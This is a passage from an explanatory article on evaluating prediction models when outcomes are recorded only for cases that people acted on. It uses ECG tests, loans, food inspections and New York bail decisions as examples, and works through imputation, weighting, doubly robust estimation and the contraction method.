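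The most striking result came from the model for unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart that can leave the ECG looking normal and does not cause the muscle damage a blood test would detect. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of the angina model's scores had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. Part of this may have a simpler cause than selective testing. In the Chongqing data, most patients with a heart attack were counted as not having unstable angina, so a model could reduce its errors by giving low scores to ECGs that showed a heart attack. That explanation would not apply to the three models trained on artery treatment.

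### Why normal ECGs came to look dangerous

Schubert and colleagues explain the reversal by dividing disease into a part that shows on the ECG and a part that does not. Doctors rarely send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation unless something else worries them, such as the type of pain or a blood test result. Many of the tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have disease that the ECG cannot show. A model that has only the ECG learns from these patients that a normal trace is a bad sign, even though most untested patients with normal ECGs are well.

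In their simulation, each patient has an ECG signal between 0 (normal) and 1 (very abnormal). In the version below, 70% of disease does not show on the ECG. Doctors can also see a warning sign that the model cannot, which appears in 90% of patients whose disease does not show on the ECG and in 10% of all other patients. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Among patients without the sign, they test 5% if the ECG is completely normal, rising steadily to 90% if it is very abnormal. These settings imply the following shares of patients with disease.

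| Group | Normal ECG | Very abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

When the ECG is very abnormal, doctors test 90% of patients whether or not they have the warning sign, so the tested and untested groups are alike. When the ECG is normal, whether doctors test depends almost entirely on the sign, and most patients whose disease doesn't show on the ECG end up in the tested group. A model trained on tested patients will rank a normal ECG as higher risk than a very abnormal one, because the disease rates in that group are 75% and 56%. Among untested patients the rates are 14% and 56%, so the very abnormal ECG should rank higher.

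More data would not help. The researchers calculated the exact risk among tested patients rather than estimating it from a sample. This risk, which a flexible model would reach with unlimited data, still had an AUROC of only 0.38 among the untested. A larger sample would bring a model closer to the figure of 75%, which is correct for tested patients but wrong for the others. Giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested patients did not help either, because the warning sign was not in the ECG.

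Chen, Li and Mao (2025) make the corresponding point about scoring in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. As the number of cases grows, the error rate measured on labelled cases approaches the true error rate among cases like those that decision-makers chose. This generally differs from the error rate across the whole population, so even a very large test set can give a precise but wrong estimate of the population error rate.

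The reversal needs both conditions. It did not occur in the simulation when doctors tested patients at random, or when invisible disease made up less than roughly 35% to 40% of the total. The regulator could easily meet both. Suppose staff sometimes inspect a site despite a bland written report, because the caller sounded frightened on the phone, and these visits often turn up violations. The data does not include the call recordings, so a model trained on inspection results may learn to associate bland reports with violations. It may then rank other bland reports, from callers who did not sound frightened, in its top 200. Some of the 80 newly chosen reports could be there for this reason, and V would then be low.

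### A model that chooses its own labels

So far, people have chosen the cases and the model has learned from them. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, the model does both. A small example with a single feature is easiest to follow in terms of loans.

A lender has two types of applicant, coded x = −1 and x = 1. Nine in ten are of type −1, and every applicant of either type would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which can lie anywhere from 0 to some maximum B. The score is θ × x, and the lender grants the loan if the score is zero or more. The same score gives the predicted probability of repayment:

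P(repay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)).

If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, the best choice would be θ = 0, which gives everyone a probability of 50%. A larger θ raises the prediction for the one in ten applicants of type 1, but lowers it for the nine in ten of type −1, who also repay.

Suppose instead that the lender starts with θ slightly above zero. Applicants of type −1 now score just below zero and get no loans, so the lender sees outcomes only for type 1, all of whom repay. When it retrains the model on these borrowers, a higher θ always fits the data better, so θ rises all the way to B. If B is 5, the new model gives type 1 a 99.3% chance of repaying and type −1 a 0.7% chance. In the next round the lender again lends only to type 1, and all of them repay. The model therefore appears almost perfect, and the lender never learns that it is turning away nine in ten of the applicants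 who would repay.

The example is deliberately crude. The model cannot predict that both types repay, and most lenders make some exceptions that would reveal the mistake. But the example shows that a model can keep making this mistake even when the applicants are the same in every round. More rounds and more applicants don't help, because all the new labels come from type 1.

The regulator is partly protected for now because its staff inspect some sites that the model would not select, which is how it knows about the 12 violations at the dropped sites. If it lets the model choose all 200 inspections, next year's records will contain hardly any results from the kinds of report that the model does not select, and violations at those sites could double without changing any number the analysts see.

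Self-chosen labels can also make a good model appear to be failing. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether common laboratory tests would come back abnormal. They then simulated an alert that advised doctors not to order a test when the model predicted its result with near certainty, and assumed that doctors always followed the advice. The tests that doctors still ordered were mostly those with results that were hard to predict, as in the row of hard cases in the earlier table. AUROC on those tests was up to 20% below the true figure, although the models had not changed. A hospital that relied on the lower figure might switch off a tool that was working as intended.

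### Chicago's restaurants

Much of this trouble disappears if the organisation will act on every case anyway and uses the model only to decide the order. Chicago tested its restaurant inspection model this way. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, about three dozen inspectors cover more than 15,000 food establishments. The model estimates the probability that an inspector will find a critical violation, usually food at the wrong temperature, so that inspectors can first visit the places most likely to have one.

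In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their normal order and found critical violations at 258. The city's analysts then used the model's scores to work out what would have happened if inspectors had made the same visits in order of predicted risk. Inspectors actually found 141 of the 258 (55%) in the first half of the period. In the model's order, they would have found 178 (69%) in that half, and they would have found violations about seven and a half days earlier on average.

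Both schedules contain the same 1,637 establishments, so there are no newly chosen cases and no V to guess. The places left out of the test set favour neither schedule, and the analysts could use every recorded result.

The evaluation of Chicago's food inspection model had to assume that an inspector arriving on a different day would have found the same thing. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, call this the time invariance assumption. They found that two common violations involving food temperature and storage were more frequent in summer, and that among 51 restaurant chains these violations rose with the month's average temperature. Outcomes are therefore still missing, though less seriously than if the restaurants had never been inspected, because nobody knows what an inspector would have found on the date the model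 chose. This probably matters little when an inspection moves by a week, but the shifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and some restaurants with violations would have been inspected later than they really were.

A second weakness is in the labels. Chicago sorted its inspectors into six groups, and the model used the group of each restaurant's last inspector as an input. In the training data, the group with the highest hit rate found critical violations on 40.6% of visits and the group with the lowest on 2.4%. The model gave these groups more weight than anything about the restaurant. A previous visit from the group with the highest rate multiplied the predicted odds of a violation by 4.7, even if that visit had found nothing serious. The model ranked all 99 restaurants last inspected by this group in its first 234 places, and 43 of them had a violation.

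That is well above the overall rate of 16%, so the feature does predict what inspectors write down. This may be because these restaurants were worse or because their inspectors were stricter. If strict inspectors tend to return to the same restaurants, a model can score well in this test by predicting who will carry out the inspection, even though every restaurant was visited.

The city started using the model in 2015. Kannan and colleagues looked for its effects in 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 inspections prompted by complaints, from 2010 to mid-2018. They reasoned that if routine inspections were catching problems sooner, inspectors following up complaints should find no more violations than before. Hit rates rose for both kinds of inspection. The mix of restaurants may have changed as some closed and others opened, or inspectors may have become stricter. City staff told the researchers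 that changes to the inspection programme, made after feedback from the state, could explain the rise. The higher hit rate after 2015 is therefore weak evidence that the model worked.

Hit rates are also hard to compare between programmes of different sizes. Chicago tried a system called FINDER, which used Google search and location data to pick out restaurants whose visitors later searched for symptoms of food poisoning. Inspectors found violations at 52.3% of the restaurants it flagged, against 22.7% on routine visits in the same months. But FINDER led to 132 inspections, while the routine programme led to 9,495. A short list of suspect restaurants should have a higher hit rate than a schedule that has to cover all of them.

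The Chicago test loses its advantage when a model decides which places to inspect as well as when. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, tested a simple risk score on 7,953 past inspections in Santa Clara County, California. If inspectors visited only the riskiest 30% of places, they would detect major violations after 261 days on average, compared with 330 days if they visited every place, starting with those that had waited longest. But visiting every place caught 90% of the major violations, while the riskiest 30% contained only 49%. A violation that inspectors never reach has no detection date, so it is left out of the average, just as the 80 newly chosen reports were left out of the regulator's 40%.

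## Estimating the missing outcomes from similar cases

Both shortcuts in the last section set V, the number of violations among the 80 newly chosen reports, without considering what kinds of workplace those reports concern. The analysts can make a better guess from inspected sites that resemble them. Suppose that 50 of the 80 reports concern factories and 30 concern warehouses, and that inspectors found violations at 30% of the factories and 20% of the warehouses they visited. If the other factories and warehouses are like the inspected ones, then

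V = 0.30 × 50 + 0.20 × 30 = 15 + 6 = 21.

The new model's list would contain 48 + 21 = 69 violations, 15% more than the 60 that staff found. This estimate depends on two assumptions.

### Ignorability and overlap

Ignorability means that, among cases with the same recorded features, being acted on is unrelated to the outcome. In symbols,

P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0).

The left side is the rate of violations that inspectors found at sites with features X. The right side is the rate at similar sites that nobody visited, which the records do not contain. Ignorability lets an analyst use the first rate in place of the second. Statisticians also call this assumption "selection on observables", or say that the outcomes are "missing at random". The phrase "missing at random" is confusing, because the assumption allows staff to strongly prefer factories to shops, as long as they choose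 among similar factories for reasons unrelated to violations.

Overlap, also called positivity, means that every kind of case had some chance of being acted on:

P(D = 1 | X) > 0.

To judge the new model's list, the regulator needs this only for the kinds of report on it. If both assumptions hold, the records determine a single answer rather than a range. Liu and colleagues prove this for any measure of error that averages over cases.

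An analyst can partly check overlap by counting how many warehouses inspectors visited. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) points out that no such check exists for ignorability, because it would require the missing outcomes.

Both assumptions are often hard to satisfy at once. Recording more about each report makes ignorability more plausible, but it also divides the reports into smaller groups, some of which will contain no inspected sites. A lender that accepts everyone above a fixed score satisfies ignorability but has no repayment data for anyone below that score. Kozodoi and colleagues note that even then, ignorability can fail later if new privacy rules stop the lender from using a feature that the old scoring model relied on.

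### Three ways to fill the gap

The calculation at the start of this section is an example of imputation. The analysts use the inspected sites to estimate m(X), the chance of a violation at a site with features X. They then apply m(X) to each uninspected site on the prioritisation model's list and add the predictions to the known violations. If there are only a few types of workplace, m(X) is a percentage for each type, but with hundreds of features it is a regression or a machine learning model. That model has to be accurate for the kinds of site that staff rarely inspected, even though it was fitted to few examples of them.

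Inverse probability weighting uses a model of the staff's decisions instead. The analysts estimate p(X), the chance that staff inspect a site with features X, and count each inspected site 1/p(X) times. If staff inspect one warehouse in four, each inspected warehouse counts four times, for itself and three others. Suppose, for example, that the model's list consists of every report about a factory, a warehouse or a building site.

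| Type of site | On the model's list | Inspected | Violations found | Weight | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100 | 50 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Warehouse | 40 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Building site | 60 | 60 | 31 | 1 | 31 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 48 | | 69 |

The total is again 69 because, with so few types, both methods use the same counts. The methods give different answers when there are too many features to form groups and analysts have to rely on fitted models. Weighting is correct if p(X) is correct, but it can be very sensitive to chance. Each violation at a warehouse counts four times here, so if inspectors had found three instead of two, the estimate would have been 73. If they had visited only one warehouse in a hundred, each violation would have counted a hundred times.

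The doubly robust estimator combines the two models. It starts with the predicted chance of a violation at every site on the list and then uses the inspected sites to correct the predictions:

estimated violations = sum over the list of [ m(X) + (D / p(X)) × (Y − m(X)) ].

For an uninspected site, D is 0 and the formula uses only the prediction m(X). For an inspected site, it adds the prediction error, Y − m(X), multiplied by the site's weight.

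Suppose the analysts carelessly assume a 40% violation rate at every site, so their predictions add up to 80. They expected 20 violations at the inspected factories and found 15, an error of −5, which is multiplied by the weight of 2 to give −10. At the warehouses, the error of −2 is multiplied by 4 to give −8. At the building sites, they expected 24 and found 31, so the correction is +7. The total is 80 − 10 − 8 + 7 = 69, the same as before.

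| | Correct chances of inspection | Same 60% chance assumed for every site |
|---|---|---|
| Correct violation rates | 69 | 69 |
| Same 40% rate assumed for every site | 69 | 80 |

The estimate is right if either model is right. If both are wrong, it can be as bad as no correction. For example, an estimate of 80 violations in 200 sites is the same 40% hit rate that the first analyst got by dropping the unlabelled reports.

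In practice, neither model is exactly right. Ulichney and Coston show that the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so if both errors are small, the bias is much smaller. For example, if the estimated violation rates are off by ten percentage points and the chances of inspection by a tenth, the bias is about one percentage point. They fit both models on different cases from those they use for the estimate, so that overfitting doesn't distort the result.

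They tested a version of this method on intensive care records from American hospitals. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated how large its errors would be at three others with different kinds of patients. This also requires the link between features and outcomes to be the same at every hospital. When they simulated outcomes for these patients, so that they knew the true error, their estimator had the least bias at all three. In another simulation, they let an unrecorded variable influence both the outcomes and which outcomes were recorded. All the estimators they compared then became biased, and more so as the variable's influence grew. Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when ignorability fails.

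### The tattoo that is not in the data

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used imputation to study bail in New York. They assigned each jailed defendant the outcome of released defendants with similar records. They also described how this could go wrong if judges see gang tattoos on some young defendants, know that these tattoos predict trouble, and jail everyone who has one. If the data do not record tattoos, imputation would give the jailed defendants the outcomes of released defendants without tattoos, and so underestimate their risk.

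In an invented example, 100 young defendants have identical records. Of the 20 who have a tattoo, 12 would miss their court date if released. Of the 80 without a tattoo, 8 would. Judges jail the 20 and release the 80, of whom 8 (10%) fail to appear. Imputation applies the same 10% to the 20 in jail and predicts that 2 of them would have failed to appear, when the true number is 12. Releasing all 100 would therefore seem to lead to 10 missed court dates but would really lead to 20.

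Weighting gives the same wrong answer, since 8 divided by the 80% chance of release is also 10. A check for overlap would not reveal the error, because judges released 80% of the defendants with these records.

Hidden influences on a decision don't bias the estimate if they are unrelated to the outcome. A judge in a bad mood may jail someone she would have released the day before. This helps the analyst, because chance then leads to some defendants being jailed and similar ones being released. Kleinberg and colleagues argue, partly by comparing strict and lenient judges, that hidden information caused little bias in New York.

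The regulator's frightened callers could have the same effect as the tattoo. If staff inspected only the factories that these callers reported, the 30% rate describes only factories with frightened callers. If the rate at the other 50 factories is 10%, they contain 5 violations rather than 15, and V is 5 + 6 = 11. The new model's list then has 59 violations, one fewer than the staff's list, and the predicted gain of 15% disappears.

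Ignorability is especially doubtful in decisions about coma patients. Shen and colleagues point out that whether a patient's recovery is ever observed depends on the doctors' prognosis, which the model is meant to support, and may also depend on bedside signs missing from the data.

### Cases that experts always leave alone

Corrections can also fail when the data contain everything the experts knew. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption when people decide which outcomes to reveal, because those people are trying to predict the outcome themselves. When they confidently rule out a problem, they never act, so the records contain no outcomes for the cases they find easiest. Rules can have the same effect. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be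 ineligible for bail, and if judges release none of them, nobody learns how they would have behaved.

Suppose that staff never inspect a warehouse on an anonymous tip, and that the 30 newly chosen warehouse reports are all anonymous while the 10 inspected ones are signed. Weighting then can't account for the 30, because no inspected site was reported anonymously. It counts the 10 signed reports once each and the anonymous ones not at all, so the estimate falls to 63. Imputation still gives 69 if the analysts apply the 20% violation rate from signed reports to anonymous ones, but they have no evidence that the two rates are the same. If the true rate for anonymous reports were 60%, the list would contain 81 violations.

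De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' agreement to fill this gap. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which is possible because an organisation records its decision in every case. If the predicted chance of acting on a case is below a small threshold, 5% in their tests, they label the case as having no problem. Weighting can correct for the remaining selection if ignorability holds.

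They tried this on calls to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data covered 47,305 children, and the outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years of the call. The extra labels hardly changed measured performance, because few calls were of a kind that staff almost always screened out. The researchers then altered the data so that staff screened out many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on the recorded outcomes did poorly on the screened-out calls, but a test restricted to recorded outcomes did not reveal this. The altered data show that the method can help when experts are right, but not how often experts are right.

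Agreement is hard to measure when only one person assesses each case. A model may predict with high confidence that staff will screen out a certain kind of call because one person on the night shift takes all of those calls. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They treat the experts as agreeing only if the prediction hardly depends on any individual, or if several experts' decisions move it in the same direction.

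This step does not require ignorability. If staff relied on something unrecorded, such as a caller's tone of voice, they would decide differently on calls that look alike in the data, and the model could not predict those decisions confidently.

To see what happens when experts share a mistake, the researchers simulated 20 experts deciding which emergency patients needed priority. They used real patients' vital signs and made up the rest of the data. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but the experts knew that older patients and those in severe pain also needed priority. The table gives the AUROC for true need.

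| Simulated experts | Trained on admissions only | Expert decisions used where experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Guess for some patients, accurate for the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them deny priority to every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All deny priority to 80% of the women who need it | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and denies them all | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All deny priority to every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

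The method still works when the prejudice is partial or limited to some experts, because the experts then don't agree enough about women for their decisions to be used as labels. When every expert makes the same mistake about every woman, the model learns that mistake as if it were true. The researchers suggest checking how much the expert labels change the share of each group that the model selects, since a large shift can be a warning sign of bias. In the last row, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other three rows with biased experts. A large shift does not prove bias, because the expert labels may be correcting a bias in the recorded outcome.

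In these simulations every patient had a recorded outcome, so the gains came from making up for a narrow proxy rather than filling in missing labels. The researchers also analysed 46,544 calls to the Allegheny hotline. Among the investigated calls that the models scored highest, adding expert agreement raised the share in which a social worker confirmed the allegations or the family received services. The share that led to a placement stayed about the same. This suggests that the staff's agreement contains useful information about risk, but the test covered only investigated calls, so it could not check the labels given to calls that staff had screened out.

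Expert labels are also much better suited to training a model than to comparing it with the experts. If the regulator labels all 30 anonymous warehouse reports "no violation" because staff never act on them, it assumes that staff are right in the cases where the model disagrees with them. The model then gets no credit for finding violations in those reports.

### What lenders learned from rejected applicants

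According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021), the simplest way for a lender to deal with rejected applicants is to treat accepted applicants as representative of all applicants, an approach the industry calls "known good-bad". The alternative, reject inference, also uses the rejected applicants' files. Most studies of reject inference have tested it on accepted applicants, so they could not show whether its guesses about rejected applicants were accurate.

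Kozodoi and colleagues could check, because their lender, Monedo, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of the people who received these loans, 66% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of those accepted in the normal way. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) had already tested reject inference on loans of this kind.

The newer study compared several ways of adding rejected applicants to the training data. "Hard cutoff" scores them with a model trained on accepted applicants and labels those above a chosen risk as defaulters. Parcelling groups them into bands by score and assumes a default rate for each band, which can be higher than the rate among accepted applicants. It then labels applicants in each band as defaulters at random, at that rate. The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, first discards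 the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those most like the accepted ones, because they add little. A simple model then scores the rest and labels only those with very high or very low scores, and the process repeats until performance stops improving.

The table shows the average default rate among the applicants each resulting model would accept, if the lender took the safest-looking 20% to 40%.

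| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Label them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Weight accepted applicants to resemble all applicants | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

Hard cutoff and parcelling did slightly worse than ignoring rejected applicants. Even the best method lowered the default rate by less than two percentage points. A lender whose staff often overrule its software would have more trouble, because ignorability would be less plausible. In simulations where a hidden feature overrode more than 20% of decisions, self-learning did worse than a method devised by the economist James Heckman, which models the decision and the outcome together.

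Correcting the evaluation helped more than correcting the training. The researchers estimated each model's default rate from past data and compared the estimate with what happened on the random loans. Estimates from accepted applicants alone were typically wrong by 3.6 percentage points. Weighting reduced the error only to 3.2 points, and a doubly robust estimator was far worse, at 11.7. That estimator had to predict outcomes from 2,409 features, and the researchers had to adapt it because a lender never observes repayment by the people it rejects. Its accuracy is guaranteed if one of its two models is correct, but the guarantee doesn't apply when both are wrong.

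The most accurate method was off by 1.3 points. It takes each rejected applicant's estimated risk from a scoring model the lender has already used and draws a repayment outcome at random with that probability. It repeats the draw many times and averages the resulting default rates. Because this is imputation, it depends on the old scores being roughly right for rejected applicants. In simulations, however, it still did better than ignoring those applicants when the researchers deliberately corrupted the scores. Kozodoi and colleagues devised both of the winning methods and had data from only one lender to test them on, so other lenders may see smaller gains.

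Another record can sometimes replace part of the guess. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) checks whether people who were refused a mortgage fell behind on any other kind of credit in the two years after applying. This is known for nearly all of them, but it is still a proxy, since someone who misses a credit card payment might have kept up with a mortgage. The regulator could do something similar with injury reports, which employers file whether or not an inspector comes. If the uninspected factories had far fewer injuries than the inspected ones in the weeks before the inspections, 30% is probably too high a violation rate for the uninspected group.

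## Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Imputation and weighting both go wrong when staff act on unrecorded information, but comparing strict and lenient decision-makers works without knowing what that information is. In many organisations, several people make the same kind of decision, some act much more readily than others, and cases are assigned almost at random. A defendant jailed by one judge might have been released by another. As Chen and colleagues put it, an outcome that is missing under one decision-maker could have been recorded under another.

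If a court assigns cases to judges at random, every judge sees roughly the same mix of defendants, both in what the file records and in what it leaves out, such as gang tattoos. A lenient judge releases some of the defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the records show whether they came back to court.

Lenient judges reveal more outcomes because the outcome of a bail case is known only if the defendant is released. The regulator learns outcomes only through inspections, so the officer who orders the most inspections corresponds to the most lenient judge.

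### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method for comparing a model with a strict decision-maker without filling in any missing outcomes.

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate and take all of that judge's cases.
2. Leave in jail everyone whom this judge jailed.
3. Rank the people whom this judge released by the model's risk score.
4. Move the riskiest of them to jail, one at a time, until the release rate has fallen to that of the strict judge.
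5. Count the missed court dates among those still released, divide by all of the lenient judge's cases, and compare the result with the strict judge's rate, worked out in the same way.

Suppose two judges each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, and 16 of them miss their court date. The strict judge releases 80, and 13 of them miss theirs. Among the 90 people the lenient judge releases, the ten with the highest scores include 7 of the 16 who miss their court date.

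| | Released | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 16 |
| Lenient judge, after the model jails ten more | 80 | 9 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 13 |

The last two rows have the same number of releases from similar groups of defendants, so the model chose its ten people to jail better than the strict judge chose the corresponding extra people. All the numbers come from the records, because the model jails only people whom the lenient judge had released.

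However, the figure of 9 reflects choices made by both the lenient judge and the model. The judge chose the first ten people to jail, and the model chose the next ten. Contraction does not show how the model would do if it made all 20 choices, because it might release some of the ten people the judge jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved.

### 758,027 defendants in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this idea to people arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges decided whether to release 758,027 of them. The researchers set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check and used most of the rest to train a model, keeping 110,938 to test it. The model predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date, the only risk that judges are supposed to consider under New York law. It used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age,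 but not race.

Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. To compare judges fairly, the researchers grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups with at least five judges. They then sorted the judges within each group into fifths by leniency.

| Judges | Share of defendants released |
|---|---|
| Most lenient fifth | 82.9% |
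| Second fifth | 76.3% |
| Third fifth | 73.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 69.4% |
| Strictest fifth | 60.6% |

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 more defendants in every hundred than the most lenient fifth did. If judges ranked defendants as the model does, all the extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, since the most lenient judges had released enough people in that group to account for the increase. Only 33.2% did. The rest came from across the range of predicted risk, including defendants whose predicted risk was low.

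The judges could still have been right if they knew something about those people that was not in the file. Contraction tests this by using the model to choose the extra people to jail, then counting the missed court dates among those still released.

| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra jailing by judges | Judges' cut in missed court dates | Model's cut with the same jailing | Extra jailing the model needs for the judges' cut |
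|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Four stricter fifths, on average | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

Jailing people at random would also have reduced missed court dates, because a person in jail cannot miss one. The judges did better than random, but with the same number of people in jail, the model achieved roughly twice the reduction of the second fifth of judges.

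### Why jailing accounts for most of the gain

Few cities want a tool that can only put more people in jail, so Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a second policy, in which the model ranks all defendants and the court releases those with the lowest risk. Because this policy would free some people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to impute outcomes for those people.

The simulated policy reduced missed court dates by 24.7% with the release rate held at 73.6%. With missed court dates held constant instead, it reduced the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a reduction of 42.0% (41.9% in the version that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018). Both simulations assume that judges follow the model in every case.

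If the release rate stays constant, the court under this policy swaps pairs of defendants, jailing a risky person whom a judge released and releasing a safe one whom a judge jailed. Suppose the risky person has a 60% chance of missing court, the safe person 10%, and the average defendant 15%. The swap prevents 0.5 missed court dates on average. Jailing the risky person instead of an average one accounts for 0.45 of that, and releasing the safe person instead of an average one accounts for only 0.05. The second gain is small because nobody can be more than 15 points safer than an average of 15%, while some people are far more than 15 points riskier.

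New York's judges released nearly half (48.5%) of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, to whom it gave a 62.6% chance of missing court. Of those released, 56.3% did miss a court date. The researchers found that most of the simulated gain came from jailing people like these. In the later swaps, the model released even people of above-average risk, which was worthwhile only because it jailed riskier people in their place.

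Selective labels affect only one half of a swap in which some released people are jailed and some jailed people are released. The court knows what the released people did, and they could not have missed a court date if they had been in jail, so the benefit of jailing them needs no imputation. The harm done by the newly released has to be imputed, because the court never saw what they would have done if released.

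The regulator is worse off than the New York researchers, who would have a known benefit to set against the missing outcomes even if they were badly wrong about them. The regulator knows that switching to the new model would make it miss 12 violations, but it knows nothing about V, the number it would gain.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested how wrong their results could be. For example, among 100 defendants with the same predicted risk, the most lenient judges might release 85, while judges as a whole release 70. Of the 30 in jail, the most lenient judges would have released 15, and those judges' records show how often such people miss court. Even the most lenient judges would jail the other 15. The researchers multiplied the predicted risk of this last group by a factor α, up to a ceiling of 100%, and reran the simulation with larger and larger values of α.

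In the worst case, all of the people the lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The policy would then keep 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, which means about 14% fewer missed dates or about 19% fewer people in jail. The lenient judges are unlikely to have been right every time, so the true gain from following the model was probably larger.

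The researchers repeated the simulation with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties, this time predicting both missed court dates and new arrests. The model reduced these by 18.8% at the same release rate, or reduced jailing by 24.5% without increasing either. The data do not identify the judges, so the researchers could not use contraction, and the national result depends on imputation alone.

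### When the comparison between judges is fair

New York does not assign judges to cases by lottery, but the argument is that one Monday in a Brooklyn courthouse is much like another Monday that month, and the judge is whoever happens to be working. Kleinberg and colleagues found that, within such groups of cases, defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency. They could not check unrecorded characteristics, but it is hard to see how frightening defendants would end up with strict judges if defendants with long criminal records did not.

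A workplace regulator might fail this test. If a former builder on the staff reads all the scaffolding complaints, her cases differ from everyone else's, so the regulator cannot use her hit rate to estimate what others would have found.

Economists call the identity of the judge an instrumental variable, something that affects the decision but is not otherwise connected with the outcome. Chen and colleagues, who regard contraction as a heuristic, formally state three conditions. Judges must differ in how often they release people with the same recorded features. The choice of judge must be unrelated to the defendant's unrecorded features and true outcome. The recorded outcome must depend only on the decision and the true outcome.

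The last condition may not hold in bail cases. Judges also set sums of money that defendants lose if they stay away, so the same person might return to court under one judge and not under another. Judges may also have meant to jail the riskiest defendants and set bail too low to keep them there. But Kleinberg and colleagues found the same pattern among defendants released without any payment, where 59.2% of the riskiest 1% missed court.

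The most lenient judges may also be unusually good at noticing danger signs that are not in the file. If so, the people they release will be safer than their records suggest, and the model will get credit for the judges' skill when it selects more of that group to detain. The comparison between the strict judge and the lenient judges combined with the model would still be correct, but a court that gave the model to an ordinary judge would get worse results than the comparison would lead it to expect.

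To test for this, the researchers trained a model only on people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then used it to predict how often people released by stricter judges would miss court. If the lenient judges had been detaining people with risks the file did not show, these predictions would have been too low. They were about right for each of the four stricter groups. The researchers also looked at judges who released more people in some groups of cases than in others. If judges do this because some defendants look safer in ways the file does not show, those defendants should miss court less often than the model predicts. The estimated relationship was 0.012 (standard error 0.012), so there was no sign of this effect.

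Because these tests compare judges with one another, they would miss a skill that all judges share, such as recognising the same tattoo. A shared skill does not invalidate contraction, but it would make the imputed outcomes in the swap simulation too optimistic. The worst-case calculation protects better against that.

A further experiment suggests that New York judges had little such skill on balance. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, without any data on who had missed court. They then used this "predicted judge" to choose the extra people to jail. It matched the second fifth's 9.9% reduction by raising the jailing rate 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the real judges. Real decisions differ from predicted ones only because of factors outside the data, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's mood, and these differences made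 the results worse. Averaging over many judges might have given the predicted judge an unfair advantage, so the researchers also built a separate model for each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also did better than the real judges.

Contraction also cannot test a model that is more lenient than the most lenient decision-makers. Even the most lenient fifth of New York judges jailed 17.1% of defendants, and comparing judges does not show what those defendants would have done if released. A model that proposed to release 90% of defendants therefore could not be tested this way. The same problem arises wherever all staff make the same decision. If no officer ever inspects a warehouse on an anonymous tip, comparing officers cannot show what those inspections would have found.

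Finally, a model may do better than judges on the outcome in the data but worse on something else they care about. In New York, a model trained on missed court dates also reduced new arrests, by 11.1%, and the researchers could hold racial disparities in jail steady with almost no loss of performance. The economist Ashesh Rambachan, who has developed a test for systematic mistakes by judges, is more guarded. Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions* quotes his view that replacing judges altogether "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective".

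### Hospital shifts that test more

Hospital shifts can be compared in the same way as judges. A patient with chest pain does not choose which doctors are on duty, and some shifts send more patients for heart tests than others. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used these differences to check a model that predicts which emergency patients have a heart attack that a test would reveal.

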